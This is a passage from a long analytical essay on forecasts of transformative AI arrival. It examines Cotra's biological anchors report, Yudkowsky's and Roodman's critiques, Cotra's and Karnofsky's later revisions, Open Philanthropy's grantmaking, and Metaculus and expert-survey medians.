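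In Yudkowsky's essay, the OpenPhil character turns this into a dilemma. If brute force would work, the estimate is an upper limit, so it is informative. If brute force might fail even with that much computation, Yudkowsky can't be sure that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice" in this and revises his position to say that the biological estimate is nearly worthless as evidence about dates and, separately, that his own model of the subject implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

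Nothing that has happened so far could have disproved Karnofsky's limits for 2060 and 2100, but his own later estimate conflicts with the one for 2036. In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he put the probability above 50% by about 2031, outside the range he had found reasonable four years before. If brute force works, an upper limit on cost can rule out very late dates, but it can't show how much sooner somebody will find a cheaper way. This defence of the model therefore helps least with the early dates, on which Open Philanthropy's spending decisions mostly depended.

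Doubt about the model is no reason to move the date later, either. Yudkowsky invented a character, Humbali, who says that anyone unsure of an early date should spread their probability over more years, which gives a later median. But someone who spread it so widely that the median was 50,000 years away would be about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is a very confident prediction. Alexander made the same point in 2026 about critics who had treated the flaws in Cotra's forecast as grounds for expecting nothing unusual to happen.

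### The evidence from kidneys and solar panels

Rohin Shah, who used to edit a newsletter on AI alignment, offered a more modest defence in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He called the approach "the worst form of timelines prediction", except for all the others, and thought it was a better guide than asking yourself how close AGI feels.

He answers the argument about watts by saying that people have tried comparing natural and artificial designs in a few cases where they know the answer, and it "kinda sorta works". Cotra used these comparisons, of kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels, to adjust her estimate. They suggest that human designs trail natural ones by a few orders of magnitude, and by similar amounts in unrelated fields.

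Shah admitted that this is strange, since nothing about how a kidney works explains why the same gap should apply to a brain. The written evidence for it was an eight-page document with very rough estimates. He didn't think he could repeat the analysis, because he wasn't sure how the quantities to measure had been chosen. He also wasn't sure why one should compare the sizes of a brain and a network rather than the computation used to train each.

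He suggested several ways to strengthen it. Researchers could write down the rule for choosing measurements, add more pairs, and repeat the exercise for the technology of 1950 and 2000. If the gap is about the same across fields at every date, it must also have closed at about the same speed in each, which is easy to check against the history of technologies such as solar panels and artificial kidneys. A theory of why the gap is similar across fields would also help. Perhaps evolution and human engineers are both so far from the best possible designs that the difference between their results depends mainly on how hard each has searched.

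Shah quoted a similar verdict that Alexander had reached in 2022. If natural and artificial designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and if computation drives progress, Alexander wrote of the report, then "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". This is weak praise for the landmark forecast in its field, but it's probably about right because the evidence is thin.

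Another participant asked Shah whether a slightly crazy argument should change anyone's views much, even if it is the best one available. Shah thought it could if you started with almost no opinion, and added that an organisation has to decide how to spend its money anyway. Yudkowsky preferred to say "I don't know" and to adopt plans that work with two years' warning or less. A weak forecast adds little for someone who can do that, but a grantmaker choosing between a quick project and a 20-year one has to bet on a date, at least implicitly.

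### Averaging hypotheses that can't all be true

The economist David Roodman raised a different problem when he reviewed an early draft in April 2020. Cotra's anchors contradict one another, and she dealt with this by averaging their probability distributions. Roodman thought that this threw information away. All the anchors are attempts to measure one quantity, the computation that transformative AI requires, and the usual way to combine several measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result:

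average: *p*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*) + …

product: *p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₁(*x*) × *p*₂(*x*) × …

The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose that the short-horizon anchor, centred on 10³¹ FLOP, and the long-horizon anchor, centred on 10³⁸, are each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Their equally weighted average has one hump at each centre and little between them. Their product has a single narrow hump at about 3 × 10³⁴, where each original curve is at about a fifteenth of its peak.

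Multiplying two probability distributions is right when they come from separate measurements of the same quantity, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room. Several readers of the review objected that Cotra's anchors are more like rival theories, and that seems correct for these two. Training on feedback that arrives within minutes is either enough or it isn't, and if those are the only possibilities, the answer lies near one of the two peaks. Averaging the distributions keeps both peaks, so the disagreement stays visible.

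The evolution anchor fits the objection less well. Cotra treated it partly as an upper bound, an amount of computation that would surely be enough, rather than as a rival theory of what developers will need. She could have reduced it to allow for how much better engineers search than evolution does. Roodman preferred a single model with two levels, in which training a network corresponds to an animal's learning during its life and researchers' trials of different designs correspond to evolution. The lifetime and evolution anchors would then describe parts of one process instead of being competing estimates.

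The argument came back in 2026, when Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave the plausible one in the middle. One critic of his article argued that this doesn't excuse including the extreme anchors. If a forecaster includes hypotheses as odd as adding up the computation of every nematode in history, he wrote, we should also distrust the reasoning behind her sensible-looking ones.

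Alexander's arithmetic is roughly right for the median. If each anchor counts as a single date, dropping the lifetime and evolution anchors leaves the median at 2044, the medium-horizon date. But the two anchors don't cancel out for early dates. The full model gives about an 8% chance by 2030. The lifetime anchor has a weight of only 5%, but it reaches its own median in about 2028, so it supplies at least 2.5 of those 8 percentage points.

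The critic's suspicion is reasonable, but it can't settle whether the middle anchors are sound. The evidence for those anchors comes from experiments on how much data neural networks need and doesn't depend on nematodes.

### Are reasoning models the new method?

Training models to reason at length lets developers get better answers by using more computation at run time instead of a larger model. Alexander accepted that this changed the trend, but he thought the change was too small to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted, and noted that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

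His critic replied that this was the kind of thing Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If performance kept rising anyway, training computation was no longer a good measure of progress, and Cotra's forecast depends on that measure.

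Another reader defended Cotra. He thought that reasoning had brought about two years of progress almost for free, and that further gains would be hard because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. He also estimated that the new training was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary training on text, and thought it had looked impressive partly because developers had started from almost nothing.

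If the gain was a single jump of two years, Alexander is right about its size. At 10.7 times a year, two years of growth in effective compute covers about two of the 11 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. It would move a forecast date by two years, so it can't explain a difference of twenty.

There are signs of a lasting change in speed, which would matter much more than a single jump. At the faster doubling rate since mid-2024, METR's time horizons grow 64-fold in two years, compared with 11-fold at the old rate. After a single jump, growth should have returned to the old rate. The claim about cost hasn't held up so far either, at least on METR's tasks, where AI is still far cheaper than people. But developers also spent more and changed their training in other ways over the same period, so nobody can credit the whole acceleration to reasoning.

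Reasoning also makes Cotra's central quantity less definite. She asked how much training a model needs if it runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. If a less trained model can compensate by thinking for longer, the training requirement depends on how much compute is used to run the model. Her distributions are wide enough to absorb a trade-off of one or two orders of magnitude, but a trade-off of six would mean she had estimated the wrong quantity, much as Moravec did.

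### Right about the direction

Newer forecasts are mostly earlier than 2050, as Yudkowsky said they should be, but this doesn't show that he was right to reject the brain as a guide. If the brain is no guide at all, an estimate based on it could be either too early or too late. Yudkowsky expected it to be too late because he believed people would find methods that need less computation.

The OpenPhil character argued that the same belief would have given the wrong answer in 1988. Moravec's date assumed that engineers would need about as much computation as the brain uses, so someone confident that they would find a way to use less should have predicted AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky replied that he had called Moravec's figure too high, but had also called it useless for timing, because it left out how much knowledge AGI would take and how fast that knowledge was growing. The character asked how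 anyone could have known, before the date passed, that the estimate was useless and not just too high. Yudkowsky gave this criticism some weight, but still thought the right answer at the time was "I don't know".

He also deserves credit for aiming his examples of Go and GPT-2 at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later turned out to be furthest off. He offered no better rate, though, because he thought no rate could make the method work. Cotra's defenders say that she used a sound method with a bad number. Both sides would expect the forecast to come out too late, so that error doesn't show which side is right.

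Some experiments could help settle the dispute. Researchers could train the network designs of 2012 or 2017 with more and more computation and compare them with current ones. If the old designs need a constant multiple of the computation that current designs use to get the same results, Cotra's way of measuring progress, as a halving time for the computation required, is sound. If the multiple keeps growing until the old designs can't catch up with any amount of computation, Yudkowsky is right that a halving time hides what matters. The advantage of transformers over older designs seems to grow with scale, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

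Researchers could also test the anchors on abilities that machines already have. The brain's visual system has a size and a learning time, so Cotra's formula gives a training requirement for human-level object recognition, and researchers know roughly how much computation the real systems needed. One commenter suspected that the model would have put the date for vision too late. Forecasters could correct a consistent error, for example by dividing by 100 if the formula overshoots by about that factor for vision, speech and several other abilities. But if the formula is ten times too low for one ability and a million times too high for the next, the comparison with brains is as uninformative as the one based on watts.

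When transformative AI arrives, the amount of computation used to train it will be weaker evidence about who was right than it may seem, because almost any plausible amount would probably fall within a range of 22 orders of magnitude. How developers built the system will be better evidence. A large network descended from those of 2020 would support Cotra, especially if its training needed close to the medium-horizon amount of computation after adjusting for better algorithms. A system that the methods of 2020 could not have produced with any amount of computation would support Yudkowsky, even if it arrived in 2050.

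## How Cotra and Open Philanthropy shortened their dates

Within two years of posting her draft report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and her later forecasts centre on the early 2030s. The dates are not all directly comparable because she also changed the event she was forecasting, so the table gives both the event and the date.

| Stated | Event | Forecast |
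|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Software with the impact of the Industrial Revolution, able to raise growth to 20 to 30% a year | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI, with automating most AI research now counted as enough | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| November 2023 | AI reaches top scores on new tests made up of tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours | some time in 2026 |
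| January 2025 | AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by about ten | roughly 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 |
| October 2025 | AI outdoes the best people at any task they can do remotely on a computer | early 2030s |
| January 2026 | The leading AI company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than 25% | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI beats the leading expert in every field at ambitious long-term goals, at similar cost and speed | 5% by the end of 2026 |

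Two rows of the table are reconstructions. In November 2023, Cotra debated timelines with Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. The row for that month gives the forecast she recalled, in January 2025, having held at the time. She added that her dates had since moved much earlier, to only a year or two after those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. A reader worked out the percentages in the January 2025 row from that remark.

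Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, published the October 2025 forecast four months after recording it, so it predates the January 2026 forecasts. It most closely matches what Cotra had in mind in 2020, a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She thought such systems might be able to run the whole AI supply chain, from raw materials to chip factories, without human labour within another year or two. If so, growth of 20 to 30% a year could begin in the mid-2030s, about 15 years before her original median.

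### The seven reasons she gave in 2022

Cotra listed her reasons for the move to 2040 roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020, she had pictured AI automating science in general, which would speed up all technology. By 2022, she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce others that could do science. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, automated researchers that made it ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of science.

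One reader objected that AI research is limited mostly by computation. The reader argued that the latest record scores on two difficult tests had come from fairly simple methods run with huge amounts of computation, and that removing the human researchers would not have made the computers any faster. Cotra's tenfold speed-up depends on this objection being mostly wrong.

Her second reason was that long-horizon training now seemed less necessary. In the report, she had wanted long horizons mainly so that a model could learn to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. She had since seen little evidence that such training was getting cheaper, but she now doubted that the first transformative models would need this skill at all. A model that writes code for AI research can learn from all the public code online, companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the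 reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and trial and error behind its experiments.

She then added an anchor she called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. The median horizon for her short-horizon anchor was 32 subjective seconds, but a language model's is about one second, so the new anchor needs about a thirtieth of the computation. With her other 2020 inputs, it becomes affordable in about 2032 by the hand calculation, four years before the short-horizon anchor.

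The fourth reason was that early AI products could speed up further progress, an effect Davidson later modelled. If the products made money, spending on research would grow faster than in the past, and AI might do some of the research itself.

Cotra's fifth reason was the continued success of deep learning. Her model had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, so two more years of success raised her confidence only slightly. Her sixth reason was that some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She wasn't sure how much weight to give them, because she could predict little from her method about what the models of 2022 should be able to do. She illustrated the difficulty by asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for it over millennia.

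She put the price correction last, although by itself it brings the medium-horizon anchor forward by about four years.

### New evidence or a new definition?

Only the fifth and sixth reasons rest mainly on what happened in AI after Cotra finished the report. The price correction mostly fixed an old estimate. Her three most important reasons came from reconsidering what AI would have to do, which she could in principle have done in 2020.

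Cotra also expressed the change in her forecast as a likelihood ratio, which compares the odds of an event before and after an update. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds in 2020 = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18

odds in 2022 = 0.35 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.54

likelihood ratio = 0.54 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3

Cotra judged that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability of arrival by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that date. Much of the revision therefore moved probability from the years just after 2036 to earlier ones, and the chance she gave to arrival between 2036 and 2050 fell from 35% to 25%.

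A likelihood ratio measures evidence only if both probabilities are for the same event. Suppose, for illustration only, that in 2020 Cotra would have given a 22% chance to the easier event, the automation of most AI research by 2036. Her odds would have been about 0.28, and new evidence and further thought would account for a ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.

How much the lower bar matters depends on Cotra's claim that automated AI research leads quickly to everything else. If it does, the two events arrive within a year or two of each other, and her 2040 median is also roughly a forecast of the original event. If a shortage of computation or slow work in the physical world delays the rest, her median is largely a forecast of an easier event. One participant in Yudkowsky's 2025 discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, insisted on the original definition and kept a median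 of about 2045.

Readers of the 2022 update also found the shape of Cotra's forecast odd. She put the chance of TAI arriving by 2026 at about 10%, then added only 5 percentage points for the next four years and 20 for the six after that. After 2040, the chance fell from almost 4 points a year to 1. Her numbers implied only a 20% chance of TAI arriving in the 2040s if it hadn't arrived by 2040. Cotra accepted that more thought would shift the figures, but she defended a drop of this general kind. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started low, and that by the 2040s or 2050s it would be too high to keep growing at that rate. A reader replied that she didn't know exactly when the slowdown would come, so the curve should fall more gradually.

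### When a forecaster can predict her own revisions

If Cotra had known in 2020 that she would probably raise her 15% for 2036, and had no equally good reason to think she might lower it, she should have raised it straight away. For a forecaster who uses her information well, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

probability now = sum of (chance of each later view × probability under that view)

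Cotra can expect new evidence to change her probability, even by a lot, but she can't expect it to raise her probability on average. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that the evidence will take her from 15% to 35%, her probability has to fall to 5% on average in the other two thirds of cases, since a third of 35 plus two thirds of 5 is 15.

This rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35) of ever reaching 35%. If the chance were higher, her average later probability would be above 15%. Cotra's revision for 2036 was therefore well within the range of revisions an unbiased forecaster might make.

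A series of moves towards earlier dates suggests bias more strongly than a single move does, but it doesn't prove it. If TAI does arrive by 2036, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who started at 15% will have to raise her probability to 100%, and most of her large changes will be upward. Someone who looks only at that outcome will think she was always too slow to update. To tell bias from bad luck, we would need many forecasts about different events, including some that didn't happen.

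Medians don't have to follow the rule anyway. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance to arrival in 2040 and a 45% chance to arrival in 2100, so her median is 2040. When she learns which date is right, her median can only stay the same or move 60 years later, even though nothing was wrong with her probabilities. The rule also doesn't apply when the event being forecast changes from one forecast to the next, as it does in nearly every row of the table.

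Cotra's own list of reasons for her 2022 revision is the best evidence that it was foreseeable. She had already written in the 2020 report that models with short horizons might do a lot of valuable work and that AI could help with AI research. Two years later she gave these ideas more weight, without having learned much about them from experiments. Yudkowsky had also told her beforehand which way her forecast was likely to be wrong. He recalled saying, in substance, that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on a direction of error, "your timelines are too long".

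However, the error wasn't necessarily obvious just because one critic was right. Cotra noted in 2022 that she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, even though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too early. A forecaster who followed the majority of experts would have moved the dates later, which forecasts made since suggest was the wrong direction.

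Cotra thought she might be revising her forecast too slowly. She described "sluggish updating incentives": the further she moved, the worse her old forecast would look, and if she held on to some of it, she might get credit for having been right. If the evidence supported a probability of 35% and she moved only to 25%, anyone who knew this could predict her next revision. She also saw pressures toward shorter timelines. Most of her friends believed in them, her choice of career looked better if her friends were right, and she spent much more time imagining fast progress than slow progress.

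Cotra's near-term forecasts have changed less than her medians. In 2022, she put about 10% on transformative AI by 2026. In January 2026, she put 10% on near-full automation of AI research by the end of that year, which is at least as demanding a bar as the one she used in 2022. Keeping the probability at 10% still required some evidence for an earlier arrival, because more than three years had passed without the event.

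### Her forecasts of single years

In December 2024, Cotra also registered forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by a team called Sage, and she later reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic on nearly every test of AI ability. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the top score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She had also expected the public to care more about AI than it did.

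Cotra predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion by December 2025, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that Sage's starting figure was wrong, since a friend had put it at $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure, the growth she predicted, about 3.8 times, would have given $24 billion, which is still too low by about a fifth.

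Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions. In the 2022 update, she was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. In late 2023, she predicted that AI would need two to three years to master the new tests of longer tasks, but by January 2025 it looked more like 12 to 18 months. This was the main reason she had moved her dates earlier. However, the assistants she expected to book flights and restaurants had still not appeared, which she counted as a reason for later dates. She told Kokotajlo that if they had appeared too, her timelines would have matched his.

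Cotra forecast a METR time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In January, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. On 3 March, METR lowered this to about 12 hours after fixing a bug, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra had raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

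She explained where the 24 hours had come from. The forecast extends the trend from the starting value:

horizon after a year = 5 hours × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The 2019 to 2025 doubling time of about seven months gives 16 hours. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20, and added a little in case progress was speeding up. But METR's original paper also reported a doubling time of 118 days since 2024, which gives 43 hours, more than her 80th percentile. The trend for 2025 alone gives 54. Measured in doublings, roughly half of her revision from 24 to 100 hours could have come from figures available when she made the forecast.

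Cotra concluded that she should have predicted the next year from the most recent one rather than from the past seven. Her preference for long trends had worked better in 2020, when she refused to project a decade of slow improvement in chip prices far into the future. Neither approach is reliable alone, since someone who used only the latest year in December 2024 might have made even more optimistic benchmark forecasts than she did.

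The 100-hour figure isn't based on a single measurement. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts. People had timed themselves on only five of the 19, so the other times were estimates. Nobody may ever be able to score Cotra's forecast accurately, because METR has too few harder tasks.

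Cotra thought the measure might stop making sense at this length. Companies routinely divide a year-long software project among a team, though several people can't usefully share an hour of work on one bug. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI systems that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size, with some systems assigning work to others. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. Even so, she no longer had a trend that could rule out fully automated AI research in 2026, so she kept her 10% estimate after other forecasters had told her it was a bit high. She considered full automation much more likely in the next three to five years.

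In August, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten more of Cotra's January forecasts. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. Two AI models helped her score them. AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel. It had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but readers doubted that it could write up the results well enough for a top journal. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

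Cotra judged that such milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count doesn't clearly show this. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would happen during the year. With 60% of the year gone, AI had achieved two for certain, probably three, and four if the mathematics alone was enough. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about that many at a steady pace. Cotra also didn't automatically raise her probabilities for larger events, since she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

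### Karnofsky's larger revision

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, has moved his forecast further than Cotra has. His median was 2060 in November 2021, and *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* gave it as about 2031 about four years later.

This is harder to excuse than Cotra's 2022 update because of the limit on revisions. In 2021, he gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by 2036, and a calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. That maximum is lower for 2031, since he must have thought arrival by then less likely than arrival by 2036. But "at least 10%" is only a lower bound, and he considered probabilities of up to 50% reasonable for 2036.

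Karnofsky accepted that his old dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. In his defence, he said very few people had made equally specific forecasts that now look better. Many had confidently expected later dates, and some of those who expected earlier ones had also been too confident. He said Kokotajlo had been more right than he was in an earlier exchange.

### Did the 2050 median govern the grants?

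A 2022 Astral Codex Ten post predicted that Cotra's report would affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky started the discussion on 20 December 2025 by alleging that it had done so and that the effect was harmful. He believed that Open Philanthropy's 30-year median and low estimate of the danger from AI were "in control of funding", and that the organisation had promoted them over better views. He recalled staff telling him that the report represented the views that would determine whether his own organisation, MIRI, got money.

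He didn't think it mattered much whether the staff had argued about dates among themselves. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial grants or publicity before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He also didn't accept the defence that they had assigned some probability to early arrival. He compared this to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats.

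Rohin Shah agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020. He thought the median made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders usually plan for early arrival whatever their median is. For example, suppose there is a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a grant does ten times as much good if TAI comes that early. The early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected benefit and the later case 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so almost two thirds of the grant's expected value comes from the case the forecaster thinks is unlikely. The factor of ten is invented, but even a factor of six would make the early case worth more than the later one.

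Another participant had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. He pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and had called this belief important to giving AI risk such a high priority. The participant thought an organisation planning only for 2050 would have chosen very different projects. He had good access to the people involved, but nobody in the discussion, including him, went through the grants one by one.

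On publicity, Shah pointed to Davidson's model, which implied earlier dates than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT appeared, too late for Yudkowsky's deadline, but someone who had worked on it said the basic model and argument existed by December 2021. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously. They asked the audience to keep this confidential because they feared attracting more developers to AI. If that memory is accurate, outsiders may have had good reason to think the organisation expected AI later than some of its advisers did.

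Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers learned what their funder wanted to hear. He noted that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, the prizes went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. A participant replied that the organisation had only taken over the contest after its original sponsor, the cryptocurrency company FTX, collapsed, and had seemed unenthusiastic about the entries. Shah recalled that a staff member had refused to share their views with him, so that researchers funded by Open Philanthropy wouldn't adapt to them. Staff therefore knew about the problem, but they may not have avoided it, since anyone could download Cotra's report.

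Karnofsky questioned whether a bad median forecast implies bad grants. He wrote that a trader needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the losses, and puts much less work into estimating the full distribution of its future price. He had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought many people with the shortest timelines had given bad advice. They wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some treated the amount spent as a goal in itself. Even if AGI were a year away, he wouldn't wish he had followed their advice.

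This is a good answer to the claim that the median alone shows the grants were bad, but it leaves open whether they were good. Yudkowsky thought that money given "just in case" tended to pay for papers that did more harm than good. He also doubted that what the organisation said publicly had helped, because he thought ChatGPT finally made people pay attention. Neither point depends much on whether the staff planned for 2036 or 2050. When a participant asked whether proof that the staff had planned for early dates would change his mind, he said it depended on what would have happened without Open Philanthropy.

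The median could also have affected the size of the programme without deciding any single grant. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her new dates should in theory move money to AI from other causes, such as biological risks, but would not in practice, because Open Philanthropy could not find and assess enough good AI projects to spend as much as it already wanted to. That supports Shah's view that a different median would not have changed that year's grants. But if Open Philanthropy had expected transformative AI in the early 2030s, it might have been quicker to hire people to assess projects. In 2023, Cotra was the only person there whose main job was to fund technical research on AI safety, and she had only started making grants in November 2022.

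## Metaculus, expert surveys and superforecasters

Cotra's median of about 2050 was earlier than most group forecasts made around 2020, but later than at least one. The groups forecast different events, so the table gives each group's event and date.

The website Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, who are people with an accurate record in earlier tournaments. FRI now surveys a panel that includes both groups. Users of the forum LessWrong pooled their own forecasts a few weeks before Cotra posted her draft there.

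| Date of forecast | Group | Event as defined | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2018 and 2019 | Two other surveys | Roughly the same | 2068 and 2060 |
| Early 2020 | Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four fairly easy tests | 2050 |
| August 2020 | Metaculus, weaker question | The same | 2032 |
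| September 2020 | LessWrong users | Human-level AGI | 2047 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Software able to raise world growth to 20 to 30% a year | about 2050 |
| 2022 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Every task, as in 2016 | about 2060 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus, weaker question | Four fairly easy tests | 2028 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | 2040 |
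| October 2022 | Superforecasters (FRI tournament) | Three similar tests and a video game | 2060 |
| October 2022 | Experts (FRI tournament) | The same | 2046 |
| 2023 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2042 |
| April to May 2026 | Experts (FRI panel) | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if this happens by 2100 | 2050 |
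| April to May 2026 | Superforecasters (FRI panel) | The same | 2047 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, weaker question | Four fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, stronger question | Four harder tests | October 2032 |

### The two questions on Metaculus

The weaker question opened in January 2020 and asks when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. According to the rules, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, a typical college-educated person could easily do everything the system must do:

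- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, at the level of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, using images of the pages and fewer than ten SAT exams as training data;
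- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all of this and be able to explain its answers, so a bundle of four specialised programs wouldn't count. The question's author and two AI experts vote to settle any dispute.

The stronger question opened on 23 August 2020, less than four weeks before Cotra posted her report. Like the weaker question, it requires a Turing test, but this one lasts two hours. Participants can send images and audio as well as text, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. The system must also answer questions from many academic subjects, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

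Neither question has an economic criterion, so a system could pass all the tests without raising growth. Software could also transform the economy and still fail the test that requires building a model car.

The weaker question's median has moved by more than a decade in both directions. It was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, though only about 20 people had answered. Readers commenting on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) recalled that it had fallen to 2032 by August 2020, after the release of GPT-3, and was still 2032 in November. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives 2036 for the following February. The median rose to 2047 by October 2021, returned to 2036 in April 2022, and reached 2028 that October.

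Some of this movement may have come from changes in who was answering. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's post, and one reader counted 60 newcomers in a few days. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so new arrivals can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. The reader couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about new research papers or had joined in a panic.

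The stronger question's median in 2020 is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says it was 50 years away, which would put it at about 2070. A comment from one team in FRI's 2022 tournament, quoted by Hadshar, suggests an earlier date. The team wrote that Metaculus's date for AGI had dropped by 15 years in recent months, to 2042. If the team meant this question, its median was about 2057 before the drop, and it had drifted later during 2021. 80,000 Hours also calls its figure a mean in one place and a median in another, and a few very late forecasts can pull a mean well above the median. The median in 2020 may have been close to Cotra's, either earlier or later.

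### Why the weaker question moved later

The median forecast on Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025. By late July 2026, the median had moved 16 months later, to August 2028. A median moves later as time passes without the event, so this shift need not reflect growing pessimism.

Suppose a forecaster learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened yet. She discards the probability she gave to the dates that have passed, *p*, and rescales the rest. Her new median is the date by which her old forecast gave a probability of

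*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ 2

In the August 2025 copy, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between the published dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Ruling out those earlier dates would move the median to where the old forecast reached 68%, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier than that, so the forecasters had, if anything, come to expect arrival sooner than their old forecast implied.

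The delay may also be due more to the tests than to AI's abilities. In April 2022, a commenter on Leong's post described the four tasks as "already almost solved", but the question was still open four years later. To resolve it, someone has to show that a single system meets all the conditions, including the limits on SAT training data and playing time, or the system's developers have to credibly claim that it does. AI companies have little commercial reason to do this for an old Atari game.

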